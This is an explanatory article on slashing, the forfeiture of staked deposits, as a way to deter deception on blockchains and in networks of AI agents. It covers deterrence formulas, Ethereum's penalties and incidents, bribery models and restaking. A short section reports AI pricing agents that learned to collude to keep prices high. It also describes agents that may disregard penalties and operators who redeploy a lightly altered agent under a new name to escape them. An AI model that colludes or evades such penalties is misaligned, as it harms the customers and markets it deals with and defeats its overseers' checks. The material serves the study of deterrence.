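# Slashing as a deterrent to deception in decentralised networks of humans and AI agents

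## How a forfeitable deposit is meant to deter deception

Slashing is the forfeiture of part or all of a deposit, called a stake, when its owner breaks a rule that a network fixed in advance. It developed on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that many independent computers maintain without a central operator. Many blockchains require each validator, a participant who votes on which transactions enter the ledger, to lock up a stake before voting. Alston, Bugge and Lehr (2025) point out in *Automated Penalty Institutions on Staked Blockchain Networks* that a network of pseudonymous strangers has no manager to dismiss a dishonest member, as a firm would have for a dishonest employee. The network's designers write the penalties into the software instead. Designers now propose slashing for networks in which people and AI agents trade, make promises and check each other's work.

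Suppose a supplier locks up a deposit and signs a statement that a lot of goods comes from the European Union, then later signs another saying the same lot comes from North America. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (Cochinescu, 2026) describes a research prototype for handling such contradictions. Any observer who holds both statements can submit them as a proof, along with a small deposit of their own. Anyone can then verify the two signatures and the rule that one lot has one origin, without inspecting the goods. If the proof holds, the supplier loses its deposit and the observer earns a reward. If it fails, the observer loses the small deposit, which discourages frivolous accusations.

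### The parts of a slashing rule

A slashing rule has to specify which act triggers it, what evidence counts, who or what judges that evidence, how much the offender loses, and who receives the money. For the supplier, the act is signing two incompatible claims, the evidence is the pair of signatures, and a mechanical check evaluates it.

Alston and colleagues surveyed these choices on the largest staked blockchains. Of 75 networks that penalise a validator for signing two conflicting blocks, 63 take between 4 and 6 percent of the stake. For being offline, 65 of 79 networks take at most 0.25 percent. The difference fits the greater danger of conflicting signatures, but copying may also explain why the penalties cluster. Networks that share source code tend to have similar penalties, and Alston and colleagues suspect a good deal of copying. The usual penalty of about 5 percent is therefore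 weak evidence that anyone calculated what deterrence requires.

Most of these networks use software to judge violations, but a few give people a role. On a network called Q, for example, a group of approved participants can propose a penalty and choose its size.

Who receives the forfeited stake affects deterrence. Rewarding the reporter gives people a reason to look for deception, but it also lets a deceiver who expects exposure report itself from a second account and recover part of the stake. Destroying ("burning") the stake prevents this but leaves no reward for watching. Even with a reward, there may be too few watchers, because every watcher spends resources on monitoring and, in Cochinescu's design, only the first to report a contradiction collects.

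### How large the loss must be

Let *g* be what a deceiver gains when nobody catches it, *S* what it loses when caught, and *p* the detection probability, meaning the chance that the network both catches the deception and carries out the penalty. With probability 1 − *p* the deceiver gains *g*, and with probability *p* it loses *S*. Compared with honesty, the expected payoff from deception is (1 − *p*)*g* − *pS*. Deception does not pay when this is negative, that is, when

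*pS* > (1 − *p*)*g*.

If a deception gains 100 and is detected with probability 0.1, the deceiver expects to gain 0.9 × 100 = 90. To deter it, the expected loss, 0.1 × *S*, must exceed 90, so the stake *S* must exceed 900.

That calculation assumes that detection cancels the gain. Often it does not. The counterfeit part is already in the machine and the payment has cleared before anyone compiles a proof. The deceiver then has *g* in every case and risks only the stake, so the condition becomes *S* > *g*/*p*, or 1,000 in the example. Cochinescu recommends this stricter version as the safer target. The two thresholds always differ by exactly *g*, which matters a great deal when detection is good and hardly at all when it is poor:

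| Detection probability | Stake must exceed, if detection cancels a gain of 100 | Stake must exceed, if the deceiver keeps the 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11 | 111 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 900 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Many rules take only a fraction of the stake, so the locked amount must be larger still. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of AI agents, assumes a detection probability of 0.805 and a rule that takes 33 percent of the stake. The locked stake must then be about 3.8 times the profit from cheating (1 / (0.805 × 0.33)). Under the proposal's more pessimistic assumption about detection, the multiple rises to 4.81.

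The reasoning comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published as an article in 1968, treated an offender as someone who compares the expected benefit of an offence with that of other uses of his time. In his formula, the offender keeps the proceeds even when punished. For an offender indifferent to risk, only the product of probability and punishment matters, so doubling the fine deters as much as doubling the chance of conviction. Catching people costs money and raising a fine costs almost nothing, so rare detection with enormous fines looks like the cheapest policy. But Becker noted that offenders who enjoy risk respond more to the probability than to the fine, and he thought that data on American felonies fitted this pattern.

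In Cochinescu's model, *p* depends on how many honest observers there are and how likely each is to notice a contradiction. If each of *h* observers independently has at least a chance *q* of noticing, the chance that at least one does is at least 1 − (1 − *q*)^*h*. Ten observers with a 10 percent chance each give about 65 percent, which reduces the stake needed against a retained gain of 100 from 1,000 with one observer to about 154. The observers must be independent, because ten who run the same check on the same data are no more likely to notice a contradiction than one. Collusion can lower *p* when participants agree not to report each other or coordinate their stories so that no contradiction appears.

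Honest participants sometimes fail checks too, which raises the penalty needed to deter cheating. *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (Qazi, 2026) studies networks whose members supply storage, wireless coverage or computing. Honest members already risk a false slash, a penalty on someone who did not deceive, so only the added risk from cheating deters them. If cheats fail an audit 10 percent of the time and honest members 4 percent, cheating adds 6 percentage points of risk. Deterring a gain of 100 then requires a loss of at least 1,667, rather than the 1,000 that would be enough if honest members never failed. Qazi proves that if cheating does not raise the chance of failure, no stake and no reward schedule tied to a simple pass or fail can deter it. The required stake also doubles when the network audits half as often.

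A stake also protects a network against outsiders who offer bribes. *The cryptoeconomics of slashing*, published by a16z crypto, a venture capital investor in the field, compares two blockchains on which an attack needs a third of the validators. On the blockchain without slashing, a successful attack destroys the value of everyone's tokens, including those of validators who refused to join. Validators therefore save nothing by refusing, and a briber can win them over with almost no money. On the blockchain with slashing, only validators who take the bribe forfeit their deposits, so the briber has to offer each of them at least the value of a stake. If 300 validators have each staked 1,000, the attacker needs 100 of them, and the cost of corruption, meaning what an attacker must lose or pay to obtain a false result, is at least 100,000. An attack still makes sense if the profit from corruption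 is greater than this cost.

### A loss cannot exceed what the participant posted

Becker's cheap policy of rare detection and huge fines fails against people who cannot pay. Lawyers call a party "judgment proof" if it cannot pay in full what a court awards. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of someone with assets of $30,000 who faces liability of $100,000. That person will treat the liability as if it were $30,000, and so will take too many risks and too little care.

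Slashing builds this limit into the system, because the software usually has no way to take any of the owner's property beyond the stake. If the required stake in the example is 900 and the deceiver has posted 300, the expected penalty is 30 against an expected gain of 90. Writing a larger penalty into the rule would not change this. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish wrongdoers who are not caught from wrongdoers who are caught but cannot pay, two problems that earlier writers had treated as one. A network can have both. Better auditing helps with the first problem, and a larger deposit helps with the second.

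The deposit also has to be in place when evidence of deception arrives. Most staked networks therefore impose a waiting period on withdrawals, so that a participant can't lie, collect the gains and leave at once. The size of the deposit has to match the participant's strongest temptation to cheat. A supplier who is honest over a hundred small sales may cheat on one large one, so Cochinescu ties each deposit to the largest single transaction that the participant can report.

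Future earnings can stand in for part of a missing deposit. In one of Qazi's illustrations, the required deterrent is 20 and the largest feasible stake is 10. The network covers the rest by paying members in good standing about 10.5 more per period than members on probation, which is worth 10 after discounting. *Tempting the Agent* (2026), an economic model of AI agents that sell services, starts from the same idea. It considers whether an agent treats its reputation as capital that it fears to lose, and adds a stake to increase what the agent can lose through misconduct. Neither future earnings nor reputation works as a deterrent if the offender can easily return under a new name.

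### What the deposit costs honest participants

The obvious answer to the payment problem is to demand very large deposits. Honest participants pay for this. Their money earns nothing elsewhere while it is locked, and every so often they lose some of it to a false slash. Qazi writes the condition for an honest member to stay as

reward ≥ outside earnings + cost of the work + *S* × (false-slash rate + cost of capital),

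for a rule that takes the whole stake. His illustration has outside earnings of 2, a work cost of 10, a stake of 10, a false-slash rate of 5 percent per period and a capital cost of 10 percent. The lowest acceptable reward is 13.5, of which the stake accounts for 1.5. Raise the stake to 100 at the same rates and it accounts for 15, more than the work itself. Someone has to fund that reward, presumably the users.

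A required deposit keeps out people who cannot afford it. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions to the judgment-proof problem*, analysed laws that admit people to a dangerous activity only if they own enough to pay for harm. Such laws exclude careless people with little to lose, but also poor people whose activity would do more good than harm. He found that the best requirement is always lower than the full harm. If the requirement is set slightly below that level, the extra people it admits already have almost the right incentives, so admitting them does little damage, and the gain from including those who ought to take part is larger. A network's stake differs from a legal asset test, but it involves the same trade-off. Heavy penalties can also push honest members into wasteful caution if a more expensive way of working fails fewer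 audits.

### Observable acts and the evidence for them

*STAKESURE* (2024), a proposal for making staked blockchains safer, defines slashing as a penalty for conduct "provably divergent from the given protocol specification". The definition does not mention intent. Alston and colleagues think designers are right to leave it out, since attackers hide their motives and a pseudonymous network lacks the investigators and courts that could uncover those motives.

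Slashing therefore punishes some honest operators and misses some deceptive ones. An honest operator can lose money if misconfigured software, or a thief with a stolen signing key, signs two conflicting statements. A supplier that always falsely claims its goods come from the European Union loses nothing, because it never contradicts itself. Cochinescu acknowledges that his design cannot detect a consistent liar. a16z crypto gives another example from blockchains, where validators may quietly refuse to include someone's transactions. Conflicting signatures are enough to prove a violation, but no program can prove that a validator is censoring.

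How much deception a rule can reach depends on its evidence, which comes in four main kinds.

The strongest evidence of deception is a pair of contradictory statements signed by the same party, which is called equivocation. The judge needs only the two statements and a rule of consistency. Live blockchains such as Ethereum slash on this basis. If two different suppliers disagree about the same lot of goods, the contradiction does not show who lied. In that case, Cochinescu's rule slashes neither stake and passes the case to human adjudicators.

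**Failed recomputation** applies to work that someone else can repeat. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), a study of a registry standard for AI agents called ERC-8004, lists re-execution secured by stakes among the checks for high-stakes tasks. Another participant runs the task again, and a mismatch counts against the agent. This can catch an agent that lies consistently, but it requires doing the work more than once. How well it detects cheating depends on the kind of work. Qazi notes that cryptographic proofs almost always expose a storage provider who has discarded the data. When auditors check AI computation by sampling outputs, a substitute that takes less computation may produce results so similar to honest work that both fail the checks at nearly the same rate.

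**Disagreement with a vote** can serve as evidence for slashing when no program can settle the question, such as whether an argument is sound. In *TRUST* (2025), a design for auditing the reasoning of language models, a human auditor whose vote counts as incorrect may lose a fixed amount, and auditors with a poor record are more likely to lose it. This evidence is less direct because it shows only that a voter departed from the accepted answer. If that answer is wrong, an honest voter may be penalised for disagreeing with it.

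Proving **breach of a recorded promise** requires a record of what a party undertook and a record of what it did. An agent might promise to deliver a file by Friday, or to pay a supplier within a day. A smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds assets and moves them when its conditions are met, can detect that a payment due on the same blockchain never arrived. For most other promises it needs an oracle, a service that reports outside facts to the blockchain, and the penalty is then only as reliable as the report. Cochinescu describes a related case in which a company claims that it kept goods cold throughout, but its own signed temperature log shows otherwise. A broken promise need not be a deception, because the party may have meant to keep it.

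### Who loses when the participant is an AI agent

An AI agent can, in practice, hold a stake. Alston and colleagues mention one that had accumulated enough cryptocurrency by December 2024 to become an Ethereum validator. When such an agent loses a stake, the money may come from a budget the agent controls, which leaves it less to act with. The money may instead come from the operator, the person or company that runs the agent, or from backers who pooled their money to fund the operator's stake in return for a share of the rewards, as many cryptocurrency holders already do with professional validators.

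Backers can fund the deposit of an agent too poor to post a large one, but this raises a problem similar to that of liability insurance, which Shavell showed can make people less careful when the insurer cannot observe their precautions. An operator who stakes other people's money may likewise be less careful, unless the backers can watch its conduct and withdraw their money.

One way a penalty can change an agent's behaviour is through the agent's reasoning. If its instructions or its own records mention the stake, the agent may weigh the possible loss when it chooses what to say, but nothing guarantees that it will. Alston and colleagues argue that an agent without something like a human response to setbacks will not "intrinsically care about being penalized" and will keep pursuing the objective it was given. Experiments are needed to determine whether present language models respond to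 such penalties.

The other way a slashed deposit can deter deception is through the operator, who loses money or customers and therefore retrains the agent, restricts it or withdraws it. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists the available measures: a penalty in the reward signal from which the agent learns, the removal of tools or communication channels, and temporary or permanent exclusion. It cites a simulation in which pricing programs learned to keep prices high together. Adding a penalty for above-average prices to the learning rule sharply reduced collusion, which approached zero as the penalty grew. That penalty was applied at every training step, whereas a slashed deposit affects an agent's training only if the operator incorporates it. Idowu and colleagues also warn that an operator may prefer to change the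 agent by one percent and redeploy it under a new name.

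## Ethereum: losing stake for signing contradictory blocks

Ethereum, the largest blockchain secured by stakes, slashes validators for equivocation, which means signing contradictory statements. The usual motive is double-spending, in which an attacker pays an exchange in one version of the ledger, collects the money or goods, and then gets the network to accept a second version without the payment.

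On Bitcoin, the oldest blockchain, participants compete to add blocks by running specialised machines, a method called proof of work. Writing a second history takes real resources because a machine cannot work on two histories at once. Proof of stake replaces the machines with votes weighted by locked tokens, and a validator votes simply by signing. *Too Late to Slash* (Chung and Liu-Zhang, 2026) describes the temptation this creates, known as the "nothing at stake" problem. A validator that wants to double-spend needs accomplices, and without a penalty it can look for them by signing two conflicting blocks and waiting to see who follows. The attack succeeds if enough validators follow, and otherwise the validator has lost nothing.

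Proof of stake also allows more precise punishment. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2024) points out that Bitcoin's users could answer an attack by changing the puzzle that the machines solve, but this would make everyone's machines useless, including the attacker's. A stake is held in the ledger itself, so the network can take it from the attackers alone. Budish's earlier work explains why punishment after an attack matters. An attacker needs the machines or tokens only while the attack lasts, and holding them that briefly is cheap.

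a16z crypto traces the idea of slashing to a 2014 article by Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's lead founder, who named his proposal Slasher. Cosmos, a family of blockchains that share source code, built the first working version. Ethereum's own rule grew out of Casper, a voting scheme that Buterin and Virgil Griffith published in 2017. *Incentives in Ethereum's Hybrid Casper Protocol* (2019) describes an early form in which anyone who submitted two contradictory votes received 4 percent of the offender's deposit, and the offender's loss grew with the total that the network had slashed recently. Ethereum launched a proof-of-stake chain in 2020 and moved its transactions there in September 2022.

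### How the current rule works

Ethereum divides time into twelve-second slots and groups every 32 slots into an epoch. In each slot, one validator proposes a block and others vote. Each vote names a source checkpoint, which the voter treats as settled, and a later target checkpoint, which the voter supports. A checkpoint becomes final after further rounds of voting, each of which needs two thirds of the stake.

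A validator can be slashed for proposing two different blocks for one slot, casting two different votes for the same target epoch, or casting a vote whose span surrounds the span of another of its votes. For example, a validator would commit the third offence by voting from checkpoint 11 to 12 and also from checkpoint 10 to 13. In the first vote, the validator treats checkpoint 11 as settled. The second vote skips that checkpoint, which would let the validator support a history that leaves it out.

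If an attack makes two conflicting checkpoints final, validators with at least two thirds of the stake must have supported each one. The two groups overlap by at least one third of the stake (2/3 + 2/3 − 1), and the validators in the overlap must have committed at least one of these voting offences. *Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (2024) calls this property "accountable safety". After such a failure, cryptographic proof identifies at least a set amount of guilty stake and, except with negligible probability, nobody who followed the protocol.

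The two signed messages are the evidence. A validator puts them into a block, the other validators check them, and the reporter earns a reward, as *Security Review of Ethereum Beacon Clients* (2021) explains. Ethereum's *Electra* specification, part of the 2025 Pectra upgrade, sets the amounts. For a validator with 32 ETH, the smallest stake Ethereum accepts, the penalty works as follows.

The validator first loses 1/4,096 of its balance, or about 0.008 ETH on a balance of 32 ETH. Before Pectra this initial penalty was 1/32 of the balance, or 1 ETH, and some descriptions still give the old figure. The reward for reporting the offence is also 1/4,096 of the offender's balance, and by default all of it goes to the proposer of the block that contains the evidence. A validator that reported itself from a second account could therefore recover the initial penalty but none of the later losses.

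The network then forces the validator out, but keeps its stake locked for at least 8,192 epochs, or about 36 days. During that time the validator pays the ordinary penalties for missing votes. *Slashing penalty analysis; EIP-7251* (mike and barnabé, 2023) puts these at about 0.07 ETH when validators have staked 24 million ETH in total.

About 18 days after the slashing comes the correlation penalty, which depends on how many others the network slashed around the same time:

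penalty = 3 × *B* × *S* / *T*, up to a maximum of *B*.

Here *B* is the validator's balance, *S* is the combined stake of all validators slashed in a window of about 36 days, and *T* is the total stake on the network. The window normally runs from 18 days before the offender's slashing to 18 days after it.

| Share of all stake slashed in the window | Correlation penalty | Loss on 32 ETH | Combined loss, as a share of all stake |
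|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.096 ETH | 0.0003% |
| 1% | 3% | 0.96 ETH | 0.03% |
| 10% | 30% | 9.6 ETH | 3% |
| One third | 100% | 32 ETH | 33% |

If the offending validators hold 1 percent of the total stake, the three penalties together cost each of them about 1.04 ETH. Up to one third of the stake, a group ten times as large loses a hundred times as much in total through the correlation penalty. *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV* (Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg, 2026) puts Ethereum's total stake at roughly $80 billion. At that value, the correlation penalty would take about $24 million from offenders with 1 percent of the stake and nearly $27 billion from offenders with one third.

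A lone offender among 24 million staked ETH loses about 0.0001 ETH to the correlation penalty. This leniency makes sense because one validator cannot create a second final history, and its contradiction is probably a technical fault. Contradictions from a large part of the network at once look more like an attack. mike and barnabé wanted to make the penalty proportional to the square of the offenders' share of the stake, so that offenders with 1 percent of the stake would lose 0.09 percent of their balances instead of 3 percent. They hoped this would encourage operators to merge many small validators into fewer large ones. Ethereum kept the penalty proportional to the share itself. It also cut the initial penalty to almost nothing, so the correlation penalty now provides nearly all of the deterrent.

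### Who has lost stake, and why

*Ethereum Proof-of-Stake Consensus Layer* (2023) counted 248 slashings between the launch of the chain and 15 May 2023, 230 for votes and 18 for block proposals. In 81 percent of cases, the penalty came within ten slots (two minutes) of the offence. Detecting contradictory signatures is therefore fast and needs no investigation.

Figures from Rated, a service that tracks validators, add up to only 573 slashings over the life of the network, which has at times had close to a million validators. Operators with more than 5,000 validators account for 243 of these, but only one in the last two years that Rated covers. People who stake alone account for 227, including 62 in those two years. Alston and colleagues offer a likely explanation for the improvement among large operators. They say the penalties led professional firms to build safeguards against accidental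 double-signing, and that some now advertise that they have never lost a stake.

The well-documented cases are accidents. In February 2021 a technical fault cost 75 validators run by the company Staked about 18 ETH in total, then worth about $30,000, according to The Block's *Seventy-five Eth2 validators got slashed this week due to a bug* (2021). On 10 September 2025 the network slashed 39 validators belonging to Ankr, another staking company. SSV Network, whose software the validators ran on, reported that Ankr had confirmed its staff mistakenly started a second copy of them outside the SSV system during maintenance. SSV had an interest in clearing its own software, but its logs also showed no sign of double-signing. According to the trade publication Unlock Blockchain, another case that day occurred because the staking company Allnodes created duplicates while moving validators to a new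 setup.

Press reports put the loss from the September 2025 slashing at about 0.3 ETH ($1,300) per validator. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum slashing wipes funds of 40 validators punished for double-signing* took that figure from a single validator and applied it to the rest. Under the current rule, a 32-ETH validator slashed in a group this small should lose roughly 0.1 ETH, so either that validator had a much larger balance or the figure is wrong for the group.

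Together these incidents account for 115 of the 573 slashings, about a fifth. Rated also lists nine slashings at one operator around November 2025 and six at another around March 2026 without giving causes, so the exact share caused by mistakes is unknown. None of the incident reports describes an attempt to rewrite the ledger, but this doesn't prove that slashing deters attacks. A successful attack needs a third of the stake, which is hard to assemble with or without a penalty, and a smaller attempt would gain nothing.

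Someone who steals a validator's signing key can also demand a ransom by threatening to get the validator slashed. *Game Theoretic Modelling of a Ransom and Extortion Attack on Ethereum Validators* (2023) analyses this attack. The victim cannot escape the threat just by leaving the network, because a validator can still be slashed while it waits to exit.

Some manipulation involves no contradictory blocks and so is not slashed. Ethereum chooses future block proposers by a lottery, and each new block changes the random number that decides it. Alpturer and colleagues study a participant that controls the last *k* slots of an epoch. By choosing which of those blocks to publish and which to skip, it can pick among 2^*k* possible draws, so three slots give it eight. They find that a penalty for missed slots, heaviest near the end of an epoch, could make honest publication the best strategy or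 very close to it. The penalty would also fall on honest validators that missed their slots because they were offline.

### Penalties on other networks

The 5 percent penalty common on other networks often amounts to very little money, though it is a far larger share of stake than Ethereum takes for an isolated offence. Alston and colleagues multiplied each network's penalty for double-signing by its minimum stake and token price. The result was about $1 or less on a fifth of the networks and no more than about $52 on three fifths. The largest was $375,600. A validator with a larger stake would lose more, but an attacker may be able to split its holdings among many small validators, and a flat percentage does not rise when they all offend together.

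Networks also differ in how long they hold a departing validator's money. Among 54 networks with a withdrawal delay, the longest delay is 28 days, and a fifth of the networks release the money within two days. Many networks expel offenders as well, temporarily ("jailing") or permanently ("tombstoning"), though the owner can return under a new account.

Other designs, like Ethereum's, vary the size of the loss. Polkadot's *offenses and slashes* lists penalties from 0.01 percent to 100 percent of the stake, depending on the severity of the offence. Since March 2026, Polkadot has sent the forfeited tokens to a permanent account on its blockchain.

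Cardano, one of the major staked networks, has no automatic penalties for validators. Its developers argue that other parts of the design already give validators the right incentives. Alston and colleagues think a difference this large between networks must be deliberate. Their survey shows how common slashing is, but they could not test whether heavier penalties lead to fewer violations, because few networks publish a usable record of who has lost stake. The argument that slashing works is still mostly theoretical.

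### How slashing raises the price of a bribe

The best-known argument is the one about bribery in the a16z crypto article by Sreeram Kannan and Soubhik Deb, who also wrote *STAKESURE* with Robert Raynor. They derive it from the payoffs of a single validator offered a bribe to double-sign. Each validator has a stake *S* and earns a reward *R* for ordinary work. The briber promises *B*₁ if the attack fails and *B*₂ if it succeeds.

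Kannan and Deb first assume that there is no slashing, but that a successful attack makes the token worthless. They call this loss of value "token toxicity". The validator ends up with:

| Without slashing | Attack fails | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses the bribe | *S* + *R* | 0 |
| Accepts the bribe | *S* + *B*₁ | *B*₂ |

Suppose each validator has a stake of 1,000 and can earn a reward of 50. A briber offers each validator 51 if the attack fails and 1 if it succeeds. A validator who accepts ends up with 1,051 instead of 1,050 if the attack fails, and 1 instead of 0 if it succeeds, so accepting is better either way. Every validator therefore accepts, the attack succeeds, and the briber pays each of them 1.

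With slashing, the network takes the stake of those who double-sign, and the model assumes that the tokens of everyone else keep their value:

| With slashing | Attack fails | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses the bribe | *S* + *R* | *S* |
| Accepts the bribe | *B*₁ | *B*₂ |

The same offer now leaves a validator with 51 instead of 1,050 if the attack fails, and with 1 instead of 1,000 if it succeeds. The briber would have to promise at least 1,000 for a successful attack, so the cost of corruption is at least a third of all the stake. Slashing makes the most difference for a service whose failure would not affect the price of the staked token, as can happen on EigenLayer, where one stake backs several services.

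In June 2023, according to *STAKESURE*, Ethereum carried about $410 billion in assets and had about $33 billion staked, so corrupting a third of the validators would have cost about $11 billion. Deb and his co-authors argue that an attacker could not take most of the $410 billion, because users who keep their assets on Ethereum can follow the history that the community accepts as genuine. The main risk is in transactions that trigger an action elsewhere, such as an exchange paying out dollars or a bridge releasing tokens on another blockchain. They propose that such services wait longer before acting on large payments.

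*STAKESURE* also proposes using the slashed money as insurance instead of burning it. Burning it slightly raises the value of every remaining token, which benefits all holders but leaves the victims of the double-spend uncompensated. Under the proposal, people who make risky transactions buy cover in advance and are paid from the slashed stakes if an attack harms them.

All of this depends on the assumption in the second table that one history survives on which the network carries out the penalty.

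### When the network can punish an attacker

Budish and colleagues examined that assumption by asking when a blockchain can guarantee that an attacker who creates two conflicting histories suffers a loss while honest participants do not. The answer depends on how much of the stake the attacker controls, whether honest validators stay online, and whether messages arrive within a known time.

If honest participants may go offline without warning, no blockchain can guarantee targeted punishment of an attacker with half of the resources. The proof uses two groups of equal size, one honest and one attacking. The attackers disconnect from the honest group, write their own history, and publish it later. Because the network must keep running when participants disappear, an honest group that heard nothing from the other side would behave in exactly the same way. Someone who arrives later cannot tell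 which group is lying, so a rule that punished the attackers would punish honest participants if the roles were reversed.

If all honest validators stay online but messages may be delayed for an unknown length of time, an attacker with one third of the stake can escape slashing. For example, two honest groups, each with a third of the stake, may be temporarily unable to exchange messages. The attacker can communicate with both and help each one confirm a different history. By the time the honest groups compare records, the attacker may have sold its stake.

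Punishment becomes possible when honest validators stay online and delays have a known limit. Under these conditions, a protocol designed by Budish and colleagues can punish any attacker with less than two thirds of the stake. The protocol has to produce proof of guilt, get it to honest validators before the attacker can withdraw, and let them agree on a corrected ledger. It adds a third round of voting to the usual two so that the proof spreads in time. A network can punish attackers with more than two thirds of the stake if it accepts that a smaller group may halt it. For example, a network that guarantees progress only against attackers with less than 20 percent can punish attackers with up to 80 percent.

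Budish and colleagues allow the limit on delays to be days or weeks long, to cover an emergency in which validators have to contact each other outside the network. This is a reason for Ethereum to hold departing validators' stakes for a long time, and to drain the stakes of validators who stay offline while the network cannot finalise blocks. Ethereum's protocol resembles theirs but lacks the third round of voting, so their guarantee does not directly apply to it.

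### A coalition that controls its own punishment

*Too Late to Slash*, released in September 2026, concerns coalitions large enough to control the ledger. Chung and Liu-Zhang argue that validators can find willing accomplices before anyone signs a contradictory block. Stating willingness is not equivocation, so the usual slashing rule does not punish it. Their argument counters the standard claim that slashing stops validators from looking for accomplices because the search itself would cost them their stake.

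A slashing penalty is itself a transaction, so it takes effect only when validators include it in a block and finalise that block. Chung and Liu-Zhang define a "monopoly threshold" as the smallest amount of voting power with which a coalition can both finalise two conflicting blocks and decide which transactions enter the ledger. In their model, coalitions below this threshold don't attack, so there is nothing to punish. A coalition above it can keep the penalty out of the ledger until its members have withdrawn their stake. In ordinary lending, a bank or a court seizes the collateral, but here the coalition facing the penalty also controls whether it is enforced.

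Their main theorem turns this into a statement about incentives. Suppose a successful attack brings each member a gain of *ε*, and a member who suffers slashing or fails to withdraw loses the whole stake. If every self-interested validator adopts the conditional strategy, each of them ends up with:

- 0 if the willing validators fall short of the threshold;
- *ε* if they reach it.

These strategies are in equilibrium, even though nobody knows in advance how many others are willing, because no validator can do better by changing its own behaviour. Below the threshold, one validator cannot make the attack succeed, and above it, *ε* is already the highest possible payoff. Neither payoff depends on the size of the stake, so in the model a gain of $1 is enough to sustain an attack by validators with $100,000 each at stake.

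This contradicts the idea that security grows in proportion to the stake. The minimum bribe is one third of all stake only if the penalty will be carried out. Chung and Liu-Zhang also consider two possible fixes, rewarding members who inform on the coalition and penalising those who express willingness to attack. They prove that the equilibrium can persist under both, though participants must then put up deposits of their own.

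The theorem assumes that validators are either always honest or purely self-interested, and that their voting power stays fixed during the attack. It also assumes that messages and withdrawals go through on time, coordination costs nothing, the token keeps its value, and nobody outside the network intervenes. General honesty is also an equilibrium, because a validator below the threshold gains nothing by declaring itself willing if everyone else stays honest. Chung and Liu-Zhang describe the construction as idealised and do not present it as a practical attack.

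### How much protection remains

Whether slashing can work depends mostly on the size of the coalition. On a blockchain where two thirds of the stake can finalise a block, a coalition with that share can do so alone. On Ethereum, that is about $53 billion of stake at the 2026 figure. A coalition with between one third and two thirds may be able to create conflicting histories without controlling what happens next, and Budish and colleagues show that slashing can work in this range.

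However, a coalition with two thirds of the stake may include fewer than two thirds of the participants. Lynham and Goodell (2025), in *Decentralization*, interviewed seven validator operators and collected 35 survey responses, mostly from Cosmos networks. Several respondents described networks that a foundation or a few holders effectively controlled, and one reported that in most cases a small party owned the majority of the stake. The sample is small and self-selected, but the responses suggest that on some networks a few members could form a coalition with a very large share of the stake.

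A fall in the token's price could also deter attackers, since the stake they recovered in full would be worth less. Chung and Liu-Zhang acknowledge that their model leaves this out. The bribery argument still applies to small validators, because if the attack will succeed anyway, they suffer the fall whether or not they join. The fall is a stronger deterrent for a large holder whose refusal would stop the attack. But according to Budish and colleagues, there is only weak evidence that double-spending crashes a token's price.

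The remaining protection is social slashing, in which users, exchanges and software developers agree, outside the voting process, to follow a new version of the ledger that removes the attackers' stakes. The coalition cannot block this with its votes, and its contradictory signatures publicly prove who took part. Chung and Liu-Zhang say that social slashing may be the only effective recourse after such an attack. Kannan and Deb had already argued that a credible threat of it could deter bribery even on a network with no automatic penalty.

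Social slashing is slow because large numbers of people have to agree on which ledger to follow. It also works better against double-signing than against censorship. If validators are punished for double-signing, a newcomer can check the signatures and confirm that the right validators lost their stakes. An accusation of censorship comes with no such proof, so the newcomer cannot tell whether the penalty was justified or the majority confiscated the stakes of people it disliked.

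## EigenLayer: one stake behind several services

Restaking means using a stake that already secures one network to back other services too. Each service sets its own slashing rule, and the staker accepts the extra risk in return for extra fees. The best-known restaking system is EigenLayer, which runs on Ethereum and is now marketed as EigenCloud.

*Mitigating Challenges in Ethereum's Proof-of-Stake Consensus* (Li, 2024) describes how an Ethereum validator joins EigenLayer. The validator directs its future withdrawals to EigenLayer's smart contracts, so that the contracts can deduct penalties before the money reaches its owner. It then chooses which services to support, such as an oracle or a service that stores data for other blockchains, and runs their software. People who don't want to run software can delegate their tokens to a professional operator, but they bear the loss if a service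 slashes that operator.

Restaking appeals to new services because they do not have to persuade people to buy and stake a new token. In Li's illustration, an attacker needs to overcome $1 billion of stake when a service relies on its own deposits, but $13 billion when the service draws on a shared pool. The larger figure is misleading if the same $13 billion also protects many other services, because an attacker could corrupt several of them and lose the stake only once.

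EigenLayer began accepting deposits in 2023 and had gathered more than $15 billion by the time its EIGEN token launched, according to The Block's *EigenDA to accept staking delegations after Eigen token claims open today*. No service could slash those deposits then. Slashing launched on a test network on 19 December 2024 (EigenCloud, *Introducing*, 2024) and on the live network on 17 April 2025, according to The Defiant's *EigenLayer Activates Mainnet Slashing on April 17* (2025).

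By 18 November 2026 the restaked amount had fallen 28.5 percent in four weeks to $4.52 billion, according to Basis Desk's *EIGEN Falls 48% as EigenCloud Collateral Drops to $4.52B* (2026), an AI-generated news report. CoinLab's *Restaking and slashing risks explained* (2026) gives a total of $6.81 billion for all restaking systems a week later. Maldonado's *Restaking después de la fiebre* (2026) reports that restaking generates hardly any fees. Operators therefore have little reason to expose their stake to additional penalties.

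### Counting the same collateral twice

Suppose an operator with a stake of 100 runs two services alone, and corrupting either would bring in 60. Any attack costs the operator its whole stake.

| Services attacked | Gain | Stake lost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 60 | 100 | −40 |
| Both | 120 | 100 | +20 |

Each service sees 100 of collateral against a possible gain of 60 and concludes that it is safe. Both are counting the same 100.

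Durvasula and Roughgarden (2024), in *Robust Restaking Networks*, give the general condition. A group of operators can attack a set of services if, for every service *s* in the set, the group holds at least a fraction *α*ₛ of the stake pledged to that service. The attack is profitable if

sum of *π*ₛ over the attacked services > sum of *σ*ᵥ over the attacking operators,

where *π*ₛ is the profit from corrupting service *s* and *σ*ᵥ is the stake of operator *v*. A network is secure if no combination of operators and services meets both conditions.

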